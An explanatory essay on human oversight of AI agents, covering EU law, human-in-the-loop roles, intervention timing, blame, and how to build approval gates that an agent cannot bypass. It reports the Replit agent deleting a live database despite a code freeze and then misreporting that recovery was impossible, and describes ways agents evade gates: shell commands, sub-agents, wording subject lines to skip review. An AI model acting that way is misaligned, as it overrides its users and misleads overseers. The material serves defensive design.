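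The article allows some fully automated decisions, such as those based on explicit consent, and in those cases gives the affected person a right to obtain human intervention. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* treats that right as effectively mandating a human in the loop. The right usually doesn't do so under the causal test. If a bank's software refuses a loan and an employee reviews the case only after the applicant complains, the refusal has already taken effect without her.

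Article 22 also had a gap. Crootof and colleagues relay an argument by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale that it covers only the last step in a chain of decisions. On that reading, if software scored every applicant and almost entirely determined the result, a clerk's signature at the end would take the whole chain outside the article. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. As Baum and Laux note, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. If an employer's agent ranks job applicants, a manager's signature on the rejections may therefore not be enough to take the process outside Article 22.

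Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Baum and Laux conclude that well-run on-the-loop control under Article 14 may protect people better than the approver Article 22 seems to call for, and they are persuasive on that point.

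But Article 14 contains an approval gate. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. Legislators evidently regarded mandatory approval as a kind of oversight in at least one dangerous case. Baum and Laux say they are not trying to interpret the Act's own terms, so this limits how far their account applies to the law but is not an error in it.

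Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that tidies storage folders would probably fall into neither category.

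### What the person is there to do

A claim can specify the process and the person's powers but leave her purpose unclear. Crootof and colleagues find that policymakers rarely state what the person is there to do. They blame what they call the MABA-MABA trap, after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A regulator sees that an algorithm misses context, remembers that people are good with context, and adds a person. But automation changes that person's job, and she may spend the day watching for rare errors, which people do poorly.

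Only some of the nine roles they identify require any power over the action:

| Role | What the person is there to do | Does she need power over the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for circumstances, counter bias | Yes |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | Yes |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that people can accept or contest | No |
| Dignitary | Spare people from being judged by a machine alone | Disputed |
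| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | Not in practice, though fairness requires it |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | No |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Only enough to delay it |
| Warm body | Keep a human in a job | No |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | No |

Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins. One person can fill several roles, and these can conflict. For example, someone employed to slow a process down hinders anyone who wants it to run efficiently.

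Figures from Michigan's unemployment agency allow a rough comparison of decisions made with and without a person in the corrective role. Its MIDAS software accused people of benefit fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these determinations to be wrong. When a human reviewer had taken part, the error rate was lower but still 44%. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole difference.

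In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies. He found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence doesn't support. He also found that because officials rely on this assumption, the policies legitimise flawed and controversial algorithms without fixing them.

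When critics object that a tool makes too many mistakes, an agency can answer that an official always makes the final decision. The argument then moves from the tool's quality to the official's diligence, and the agency can adopt the tool unchanged. Wisconsin's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2016 about COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It called the score "merely one tool available to a court", which judges could accept in part and reject in part. That is reassuring only if judges can tell which parts to reject. Baum and Laux cite experiments by Green and Yiling Chen in which risk scores changed people's decisions and sometimes made them less accurate or less fair, even though the people formally had the last word. Workload adds to the difficulty. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports that Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule"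 with many cases to review.

When something goes wrong, the person in the loop may take the blame, as the crew of the *John S. McCain* did. The researcher M. C. Elish calls this person a **moral crumple zone**, because taking the blame protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact to protect the driver. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing at first blamed the pilots for two crashes that killed 346 people. Investigators later found that the flight-control software had a design flaw and that Boeing had misled the regulator about it, which left the pilots' training materials incomplete.

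Green proposes that institutions do the overseeing. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works, before the public reviewed the plan. Crootof and colleagues accept much of the diagnosis but don't argue for or against putting people in the loop. They want regulators to treat the person, the machine and the organisation as one system, as regulators already do for railways and nuclear reactors. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that the failures are often outside the person's control. It calls on lawmakers to recognise that some set-ups work better than others and to assign responsibility accordingly, without "scapegoating".

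Judging by the Michigan figures, more people would probably have faced false accusations if the agency had kept MIDAS and removed the reviewers. Green's argument is therefore best taken as a reason to reject a bad tool or to demand proof that the oversight works, not as a reason to run the same tool unattended. Article 14 partly answers this argument, since it requires effective oversight and not just a person's presence. But Baum and Laux concede that setting a threshold for effectiveness is hard when there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

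### Six questions to ask

A buyer or regulator who meets the phrase can ask:

1. Which action does the claim cover?
2. What happens to that action if nobody responds?
3. Can the person stop it before it takes effect, or only stop the next one?
4. What can she find out that doesn't come from the system she is checking?
5. What is she there to do, and does she have the power and time to do it?
6. What evidence is there that she catches errors?

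Mistral AI's description of its office agent covers the early questions well. The agent stops before it changes or sends anything in an external system, so it's clear which actions need approval and that the user decides before they take effect. "Stops" implies that the agent won't act without a response, but a buyer should test this by leaving a request unanswered, since Google's Jules eventually approves its own plans. The description supports the claim that the user has authority over these actions, but it doesn't show whether she sees enough to judge a request or how many bad ones she would catch.

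The British government's policy on weapons is far less specific. The government promises that their operation "will always be under human control", as "an absolute guarantee of human oversight and authority". *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training card produced with the UK's defence research laboratory, quotes the policy and describes a missile that is a good test of it. A pilot uses the aircraft's radar and other means to decide that a target is hostile, then launches the missile. It flies to a set area, searches with its own radar and calculates how to intercept what it finds.

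If "operation" means the launch, the policy's claim is well supported, because nothing happens unless the pilot acts and he has sources of information besides the missile. If it includes the missile's final search, the pilot is out of the loop according to the card, and the missile continues if he does nothing. Accountability is one of the policy's stated purposes, so he may have to answer for both stages. The policy gives no evidence of how often pilots identify targets correctly, which an "absolute guarantee" would require.

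## Specifying the authority each design gives a person

An "absolute guarantee" of human authority means little unless it specifies what authority the person has. Approval gates, veto windows, interruption and post hoc audits each give a person a different kind of authority. The specification for each should include what happens if the person does nothing, when she has her last chance to change the outcome, and how much harm she can still prevent at that point.

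| | If she stays silent | Her last chance to change the outcome | What she can still save then | What the guarantee leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | The action doesn't happen | Just before she says yes | Everything the action would change | Whether she understood the action, and what it costs to wait for her |
| Veto window | The action happens when the delay ends | The end of the delay | Everything the action would change | Whether she saw the notice and had time to judge it |
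| Interruption | The agent carries on | Just before the agent carries out the action in question | Actions the agent has not yet carried out | Completed actions, and any that come faster than she can react |
| Post hoc audit | The result stands | The end of the recovery period, if there is one | Only what somebody can restore | Effects nobody can undo, and whether anybody reads the log |

A designer will often need more than one of these controls. If the storage administrator approves a folder and realises a second later that she made a mistake, the gate can no longer help her. She needs a stop button or a recovery period.

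Silence is hardest to interpret in a veto window, because an administrator may be silent after reading the list and agreeing with it, or may be away and not have read it. The harness handles both cases the same way, so a log entry of "no objection" is evidence only that the delay ran out.

### When an intervention comes too late

An intervention prevents an effect only if the person completes it before the effect occurs. Her part has three stages, which gives a simple timing condition:

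*time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the effect*

Both sides start when the first sign of trouble appears where she is supposed to be looking. Noticing includes any time she spends looking elsewhere. Deciding includes working out whether what she noticed is a mistake, and stopping includes the time the harness takes to halt the agent after she presses the button.

At an approval gate, the reviewer has unlimited time to decide, because the action can't take effect until she approves it. Taking longer doesn't endanger any folders, but the company loses 100 minutes when she answers 400 prompts at 15 seconds each.

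A supervisor with a stop button has no such protection. The agent deletes a folder every 3 seconds, so if she stops it after 4 minutes, it has already deleted 80 of the 400 folders. If the six folders still in use are scattered at random through the list, an average of 1.2 of them will be among the 80, and the chance that she has saved all six is about one in four.

Those 4 minutes apply only if something alerted her near the start. If nothing looks wrong until a folder she recognises disappears, the time until the effect is zero for that folder and no supervisor could save it, but she can still save the others. Six mistakes spread evenly over 20 minutes come 200 seconds apart, so a supervisor who recognises the first one and stops the agent within 30 seconds loses one folder, while one who takes 4 minutes loses two.

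The condition also shows how long a veto window has to be. Suppose the administrator can strike folders off the list both during the delay and while the agent works through it. She needs 15 seconds per folder and the agent needs 3. With a ten-minute window, she has checked 40 folders when the agent starts, and it catches up with her at the fiftieth. She would need an 80-minute window to stay ahead throughout. With a shorter one, the agent gets to the later folders before she does, so the absence of a veto on them doesn't mean she approved them.

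An audit never meets the condition, because it starts after the effect. Repair has a similar condition, which is that a person must notice, decide and restore before the recovery period ends. The administrator who reads the log at nine in the morning has until two the next morning to restore the first folder the agent deleted. The emails have no recovery period, so an audit can't lead to their recall. She can send a correction, but the owners will already have read that their folders are gone.

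### The timing condition in a fatal crash

In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had put one employee at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. It told its operators to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, which helps an operator stop the car sooner after noticing a hazard but doesn't help them notice it sooner.

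The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator when that second began. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

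If the available time is measured from the alert, no one could have met the condition. But Uber expected operators to spot hazards themselves, before any alert. In the dashboard video, the woman becomes visible about 2 seconds before impact, and investigators who visited the site at night found that a person could see considerably further than the video suggests. An attentive driver would therefore have had more than 0.2 seconds, though it isn't clear how much more. The operator looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it.

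A specification for human takeover should therefore say which event marks the start of the response time. If the system raises an alarm, the designer can measure how much time the alarm leaves. If the person has to notice the problem unaided, the designer has to allow for the moments when she isn't looking. The Uber operator had a wheel, a brake and a large red knob for switching the software off. Her case shows why Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

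### Why a yes is not proof of understanding

A person may have plenty of time to prevent a mistake and still not recognize it. Before running an action, a harness can check that someone approved it from the right account, but it can't check what that person believed when approving it. An approval given after one second has the same effect as one given after fifteen.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person reduces risk effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

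The person overseeing an agent needs **causal power**, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An approval gate gives her this if the agent can't bypass it. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, and so does an organisation that routinely ignores her decisions. Time pressure can reduce a real option to nearly a pseudo-option, since she may not manage to press the button if she has only a split second to override an output.

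She also needs **epistemic access**, which is enough knowledge of her situation. She must know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what each intervention would do. Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. The storage administrator doesn't need to know what a folder contains if she knows that somebody opened it yesterday. If she has only the agent's note describing the folder as unused, she can refuse the deletion but has no reason to.

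The third condition is **self-control**. She must be able to choose any available action and carry it out, which she can't do if she is exhausted or if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Finally, she needs **fitting intentions**, meaning she wants to reduce the risk. The administrator may not want to if her manager judges her by how much space she frees. Sterz and colleagues give the similar example of a hiring manager who must correct unfair rankings but also invite only the best-ranked candidates.

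An approval gate supplies at most the first of the four conditions, so it guarantees only that somebody said yes. The other three depend on the person's information, workload and job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) discusses the job, and connects the conditions with making the work stimulating and giving the person some autonomy in it. It suggests that motivating work makes fitting intentions more likely, though designers can't rule out bad ones.

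Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, to be judged for each setting, and deliberately leave open how much is enough. Their conditions are therefore less useful as a pass-or-fail test than as a way to find what is missing. Applied to the EU's AI Act, for instance, they cover the abilities that Article 14 requires an overseer to have, and the competence, training and authority that Article 26 adds. But the Act barely addresses her intentions, and Article 14 requires that she be able to interpret the system's output but does not mention its input. For the storage agent, that would leave out the usage records from which it concluded that a folder was unused.

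### How blame reaches the person with little control

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also what make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this account, someone who lacks any one of the three is not responsible for the outcome, whatever her job title.

People seem to feel less responsible for an outcome when a design leaves them little choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Software greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last round, every action led to a crash. People left with a single action felt less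 responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt they had known less and done less to cause it. The researchers found no significant difference between having two, four and six actions.

The single-action group had much the same yes-or-no choice as a person at an approval gate. Saying no couldn't save the drone, and the group said no in only about 3% of its decisions. By contrast, if the storage administrator refuses to delete a folder, the folder is safe. Whether "no" is a real option therefore depends on what happens if the action isn't taken. The study is limited because its participants were novices, nothing real was at stake, and it measured how responsible they felt rather than how responsible they were.

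Other people may still blame her, which would make her a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) traces this pattern through several accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

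Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the automation handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. They had more than four minutes, enough in principle to lower the nose and recover. But at the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so lowering the nose seemed to cause the alarm.

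The way regulators certify autopilots helps explain why the crew was blamed. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish points out that after a failed handover, the pilot is then the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. An approval gate can have the same effect. When a log shows that the harness requested approval, the administrator clicked yes, and the harness carried out the approved action, the administrator is left as the only component that could have failed.

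Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, while its display led technicians to believe it had delivered no dose. The press blamed a computer error. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. She concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a publicised accident, before anyone has worked out what happened.

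The Uber crash is a harder case than any of these. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that the operator received three years' supervised probation, and that prosecutors had declined to charge the company. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash "not a question of if but when" by sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only". The NTSB's findings partly supported both sides. It found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her, and that Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks contributed. She had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving.

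This is only partly a crumple zone. She had the controls and would probably have had some time to react if she had been watching. Putting away a phone is also easier than keeping one's mind from wandering. But Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software drove, and relied on one person's unbroken attention as the main protection against a collision. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same outcome, which seems right here. They also caution that their account isn't a blueprint for legal liability, so it can't settle whether prosecutors should have charged the company.

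### Why name a responsible person at all

Elish doesn't recommend that companies name nobody, even though operators often absorb the blame for other people's decisions. She accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because a machine can't answer to society as a person can. She objects that "human error" usually refers to the operator's error and seldom to the designer's. If a company names nobody, the likely result is what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to a failure that none of them has to answer for it.

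Accountability may also make people more careful. Sterz and colleagues expect that someone who has to explain her decisions has more reason to inform herself and stay alert, but they add that accountability can backfire. If the administrator has to file a report each time she overrules the agent, but not when she agrees with it, she may let doubtful deletions through to avoid the paperwork. Asking for a short reason in both cases, or for a sample of each, would remove that incentive.

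Faas and colleagues recommend stating responsibilities clearly even where the overseer has little influence, partly so that she knows the limits of her own. The four guarantees offer a way to set those limits. At a gate, the administrator can answer for a deletion she approved if she had the facts and the time to judge it. If she has only a stop button, she can't answer for a folder that was deleted before she could have known anything was wrong. Whoever decided to let the agent run without a gate or a veto window should answer for that deletion. If the agent's note described the folder as unused while somebody was working in it, the supplier also has to explain the error. These assignments will be more credible if the company writes them down before the job runs.

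### Is approval always stronger than supervision?

The timing condition seems to settle this in favour of approval, because an approval gate is the only one of the four guarantees that holds however slow the person is. If the administrator falls asleep before approving, nothing happens to the folders.

But doing nothing is sometimes the worst outcome. Suppose the company ordered the clean-up because its storage will be full in an hour, after which its shop can't take orders. If the gate needs 100 minutes, only 240 deletions will go through by then, which may not free enough space. If the administrator is at lunch, none will. A supervised agent would finish in 20 minutes and delete the six wrong folders, but she could restore them that afternoon. A gate does harm if inaction causes damage before the person can notice the request, decide and approve it.

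Uber's one-second hold on the brakes had a similar drawback. Its engineers feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, and they counted on the operator to deal with real emergencies. Unlike an approval gate, the hold let the software act without the operator after one second. But it delayed the response partly so that a person could take charge, and the car travelled about 19 metres in that time. The car might have hit the woman even without the delay, since by then the software would have needed to brake harder than Uber allowed. Uber had also chosen not to use the maximum permitted braking merely to soften a crash, and it changed that rule afterwards.

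Giving a person more power over a machine can also directly make things worse. The operators at Three Mile Island overrode pumps that the automatic safety system had correctly started. In normal operation, Airbus software overrides any pilot input that would stall the aircraft, and Elish acknowledges that highly automated systems have made flying significantly safer. The drone experiment is weak evidence for the same point. The group with one permitted action made the best decisions, but Faas and colleagues had built the software to leave the correct action available in each of the first nine rounds, so in those rounds people with a single option could go wrong only by refusing it.

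Defenders of approval can reply that most of an office agent's actions aren't emergencies, and that delaying an email by an hour rarely hurts anyone. They can add that if an agent can skip approval by labelling an action urgent, a mistaken or manipulated agent can skip it for any action. Both points are sound, and they suggest that a person should decide in advance which actions may go ahead without approval, based on how much harm a wrong action and a late one would each do.

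For the company with an hour of storage left, this means treating deletions and emails differently. The agent can delete folders under supervision, because the company can restore them for a day and will run out of storage if it waits. It should hold the emails until a person approves them, because nobody can recall them once they are sent. Sending them at three o'clock instead of one still gives the owners time to ask for their folders back.

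Neither a gate nor a supervisor gives adequate protection when a wrong action and a short delay could both be disastrous, as with emergency braking. Elish reports that Google's self-driving car project decided it couldn't reasonably solve the problem of handing control to a driver in unexpected situations, and changed its approach. In such cases, people have to exercise their authority before the system runs, by testing it, limiting where it may operate and deciding how it should respond when there is no time to ask a person.

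## Building an approval step the agent cannot pass without a person

When there is time to ask a person, an approval gate protects the storage company's folders only if the agent has no way around it. An instruction such as "ask before deleting anything" isn't enough, because the model may not follow it. The company has to put the rule in the harness, or in the permissions of the agent's account, which the storage system checks each time the agent tries to act.

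### Why an instruction is not a gate

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, describe customer-service agents that are given the company's policy as a document to follow, while the booking tool accepts any correctly formed request. If the model overlooks the rule against cancelling a non-refundable reservation, the tool cancels it and reports no error.

Models may break some rules more often as a conversation gets longer. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 12 models through a scripted debugging session with a policy file that required some things in every reply and banned others. One model, Mistral Large 3, followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at the fifth turn but only 33% at the sixteenth. It still included a required incident number every time, so checking for that number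 would not have revealed the broken ban. Two other models showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a ban. Gamage used formatting rules because a program can check them exactly, and has not tested whether models stop following a ban on deleting things as quickly.

*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a more direct comparison, from a test of a program that sits between agents and their tools. The rate of unauthorised calls was 48.5% to 68.5% when only the prompt restricted the agents, and 4% to 37% when the prompt also listed the permitted tools. It fell to zero when the program removed the forbidden tools from the agents' view, since an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. This protection is only as good as the list of forbidden tools. Good instructions are still useful because, as the middle figures suggest, they reduce the number of bad requests that reach the gate.

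### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent deleted a live database despite written instructions to change nothing without permission. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, an instruction file in his project also required the agent to show every proposed change and get explicit permission first. The agent ran the database command `npm run db:push` without asking.

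SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent then reported that nobody could restore them. That was wrong, as Lemkin wrote in a July 19 post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), and he got the data back. He later described the software as a demo app, though the data was real, and said he had lost about 100 hours of work.

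Most of this account comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central point, that the agent had deleted data from the production database. He wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). The agent's explanation, that it "panicked" when the database appeared empty, is much weaker evidence because the agent was wrong about the backup.

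Nothing enforced Lemkin's instructions. Replit used a single database for previews, testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. According to SaaStr, the platform had no way to enforce a freeze, and on July 20 Lemkin reported that the agent had broken the freeze again. An approval prompt might not have saved the data either, because Replit promotes its service to people who can't code, and they couldn't tell from the words `npm run db:push` that the command can destroy records.

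### The procedure

In an enforced gate, the harness first classifies the requested action. If the action needs approval, the harness holds an exact copy of it, saves the agent's state and notifies someone authorised to decide. It records the decision, then runs the saved copy if the action is approved, or returns the refusal and the reason to the agent if it is not.

```
when the agent or a sub-agent requests an action:
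    class = classify(action)                     # 1. allow, ask or forbid
    if class is "allow":  return run(action, agent_login)
    if class is "forbid": return refusal("not permitted")

    ticket = save(exact copy of action,          # 2. tool, inputs, target
                  agent_state,                   # 3. so the job can resume
                  facts = current_facts(action), #    e.g. folder last opened
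                  deadline = now + 24 hours)
    notify(approvers_for(action), ticket)        # 4.
    pause the agent

when someone answers a ticket:
    log and ignore, unless the ticket is open and the
        signed-in person is in approvers_for(ticket.action)
    record(person, answer, reason, time)         # 5.
    if answer is "no":
        refuse(ticket, reason)
    else if current_facts(ticket.action) differ from ticket.facts:
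        refuse(ticket, "changed since the request")
    else:
        mark ticket as used                      # so it can't run twice
        result = run(ticket.action, gate_login)  # 6. the saved copy
        record(result) and resume the agent with it

when an open ticket passes its deadline:
    refuse(ticket, "nobody answered")

refuse(ticket, reason):                          # 7.
    close the ticket, record(reason)
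    resume the agent with refusal(reason)
```

The two logins make the gate hard to avoid. The agent's login can read folders but not delete them, and only the harness has the gate's login, which can. With a single login, an agent that can run shell commands might delete a folder directly, without calling the tool that the gate covers. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 decisions for people who build harnesses, and one of the resulting rules is to hide stored logins from every tool. Joshi's own harness does not yet meet that rule.

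### Deciding which actions to hold

Developers often build approval steps with ready-made software. LangChain pauses the agent when it calls a tool on the developer's list, and the developer can add a condition on the call's inputs. OpenAI's toolkit, described in *Human-in-the-loop*, lets the developer mark a tool as needing approval always or only under a condition. In both, a tool that nobody has marked runs without approval. A safer default is to require approval for any action that nobody has classified, though this produces more approval requests.

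The tool's name is often not enough to decide whether a call needs approval. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that permissions also depend on the inputs, the state of the environment, the sensitivity of the data and the expected side effects. A filter that looked for the word "delete" would not have stopped Replit's agent. Joshi recommends approving a shell command automatically only if the harness can determine exactly what it will do, another requirement that Joshi's own harness fails to meet.

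An approval condition is also weak if it checks text that the model controls. In one of OpenAI's toy code samples, an email needs approval only if its subject line contains "spam". The model writes the subject line, so a real rule like this would let it avoid approval by choosing another word. A rule about the recipient's address would be harder to avoid, because changing the address changes who gets the email.

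### Who may answer

The harness has to establish who is answering the approval request. In the sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, the program that submits an approval also supplies the approver's name, which is stored in the agent's record, so the record is only as reliable as the sign-in check the developer adds. OpenAI's sample accepts a "y" from whoever is at the terminal.

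The agent must not be able to answer an approval request on the person's behalf. OpenAI's sample code saves the paused job, including its approvals, in an ordinary file. That is harmless for an agent that only looks up the weather. But if agents can edit files in the same folder, a second agent could change the first one's approvals, so the company should store approvals where no agent can write.

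For some actions, one approver may not be enough. A code sample hosted by Mintlify also requires a director's approval for amounts of $10,000 or more. The harness should check that the two approvers are different people and that both saw the same saved copy. If each would catch 80% of bad deletions and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 96%. The second person adds much less if both rely on the agent's note that a folder is unused. Waiting for two people also takes longer, so it makes sense to reserve this for large or irreversible actions where the second person has information of their own.

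### How long a request and an approval last

In LangChain, an unanswered request stays pending, and the tool runs whenever someone approves it. Cloudflare's example sets a limit of seven days, with a reminder after 4 hours and a referral to a manager after 24. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers of cybersecurity agents to "fail closed" if a review times out, so that the action doesn't happen. This is the right default for any gate, because if the action went ahead without an answer, people could veto it before the deadline but their approval would no longer be required.

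An approval can also go out of date. Suppose the administrator approves deleting an unused folder on Friday evening, the harness is offline until Monday, and someone starts using the folder on Sunday. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes gates that authorise one exact version of a plan or of the code, and a harness that checks consequential steps against the current state. The pseudocode makes this check by comparing the facts at the time of the request with the facts just before execution. This leaves a short gap between the comparison and the deletion. Only the storage system can close it, by checking and deleting in a single operation.

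If the job starts at two in the morning, the harness shouldn't assume anyone is there. Joshi counts a run as watched only if it began with a message that the harness itself marked as typed by a person. In an unwatched run, the harness can hold the deletions until the office opens and let the agent continue with work that needs no approval.

### Whether approval reaches sub-agents

An agent can start a second agent and give it part of the job. In OpenAI's toolkit, approving the call that starts this sub-agent doesn't approve its later calls to tools marked as needing approval. When the sub-agent calls one of those tools, the whole run pauses, and the person answers the approval request in the same place as any other. By default, an approval covers one call, but the person can extend it to later calls of the same tool in that run.

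OpenAI's automatic check on incoming requests runs only for the first agent in the chain, so it doesn't cover what that agent passes to a sub-agent. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the effect. Every agent that uses the tool must then pass the check.

### Running only what the person approved

The person's answer has to control what happens next, and a developer can get this wrong even with well-documented software. LangChain re-evaluates the developer's condition for requiring approval when the agent resumes. If the condition no longer calls for approval, the tool runs regardless of the reviewer's answer. Suppose a company requires approval only for deleting folders over one gigabyte. While a request is waiting, the folder's owner moves some files out, which brings it below the limit. The administrator refuses the deletion, but the harness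 deletes the folder anyway. The pseudocode avoids this by classifying each action once.

An approved action can also run twice. If a program sends LangChain several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the valid answers may run while their requests still appear as pending. Answering those requests again would send an owner the same email twice. The pseudocode marks the ticket as used before it runs the action. If the harness crashes between those two steps, the email may never go out and someone has to check, but that is usually better than sending it twice.

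A reviewer who refuses an action should tell the agent why. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a harness that returns a denial the agent "can reason about", and LangChain and OpenAI let the reviewer add a message. If an agent asks to delete a folder and the reviewer replies that "the finance team still uses this folder", the agent has a reason to leave the team's other folders alone. After a bare "no", it might try to empty the folder instead, so the approval step has to cover every tool that could have the same effect. Developers who use LangChain should send a refusal as "reject", not "respond", because the model receives a response as a successful result.

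### How failures show in the logs

To trace a failure, the company needs a log entry for each request, answer and execution, with the ticket number, the exact inputs, the login and the time. The agent's conversation history is not enough. LangChain marks the messages that follow a refusal but not the results that follow an approval, so an approved deletion looks the same as one that never needed approval.

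| Failure | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| The company relied on an instruction | A successful deletion with no ticket |
| Nobody classified the tool | An execution that matches no rule |
| The wrong person answered | An approver who isn't on the list for that action |
| Silence counted as approval | An execution after the deadline, with no approver |
| The approval was out of date | Someone opened the folder between the request and the deletion |
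| The harness ran a different action | Inputs in the execution that differ from those in the ticket |
| The action ran twice | Two executions with one ticket number |
| The harness ignored a refusal | A "no", then an execution with the same ticket number |
| The agent found another route | A "no", then a different command with the same target |
| A sub-agent escaped the gate | An execution under the sub-agent's name with no ticket |
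| The agent bypassed the harness | A deletion in the storage system's log but not in the harness's |

The last failure is invisible to anyone who reads only the harness's log, so the company has to compare the two.

### What waiting costs

The delay at an approval step is the time until someone sees the request plus the time they take to decide. If the administrator checks for requests once an hour, each one waits 30 minutes on average. Deciding on 400 folders at 15 seconds each takes her 100 minutes, so a single request covering all of them takes about 130 minutes. If the agent instead sends one request for each of eight departments and needs an answer before it starts the next, the waiting grows to about four hours and the total to 5 hours 40 minutes.

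Cloudflare can hold a paused job for months without keeping the agent running. But the longer the job waits, the more likely the facts are to change and the approval to lapse. A developer who updates the agent in the meantime may also be unable to resume the old job, so OpenAI suggests storing a version number with the job and keeping the old version of the toolkit installed.

### When to remove the power instead

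If an agent never needs to delete live data, the company can remove its ability to do so, and nobody has to wait for approval. Replit did this after the incident by giving each app a development database that the agent can change and a production database that it can't. For most apps, the agent can read the live data through a read-only copy. *Loop Engineering* similarly keeps database migrations, writes to live data and destructive clean-up outside the agent's authority.

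An isolated environment suits work that the agent can do on a copy, such as rewriting software. Mistakes there affect only the copy, and a person decides once whether to publish the result. A gate suits actions that the agent has to take outside that environment, but that a person can judge one at a time. Sending email usually needs a gate, because the agent can draft messages in isolation but has to send them to real people.

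Replit still needs an approval step even though it has separated the development and production databases. When a user publishes an app, Replit takes the changes the agent made to the development database's structure and applies them to the production database. It first flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy, and waits for approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, the data in that column is lost.

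## Choosing what the person approves and how it is shown

A Replit user who publishes an app approves a set of database changes at once. Replit could instead ask her about every command or show her only the finished app. How much a person approves at once is the **granularity** of the approval, and it limits which mistakes they can notice.

Agents ask for approval in five main units:

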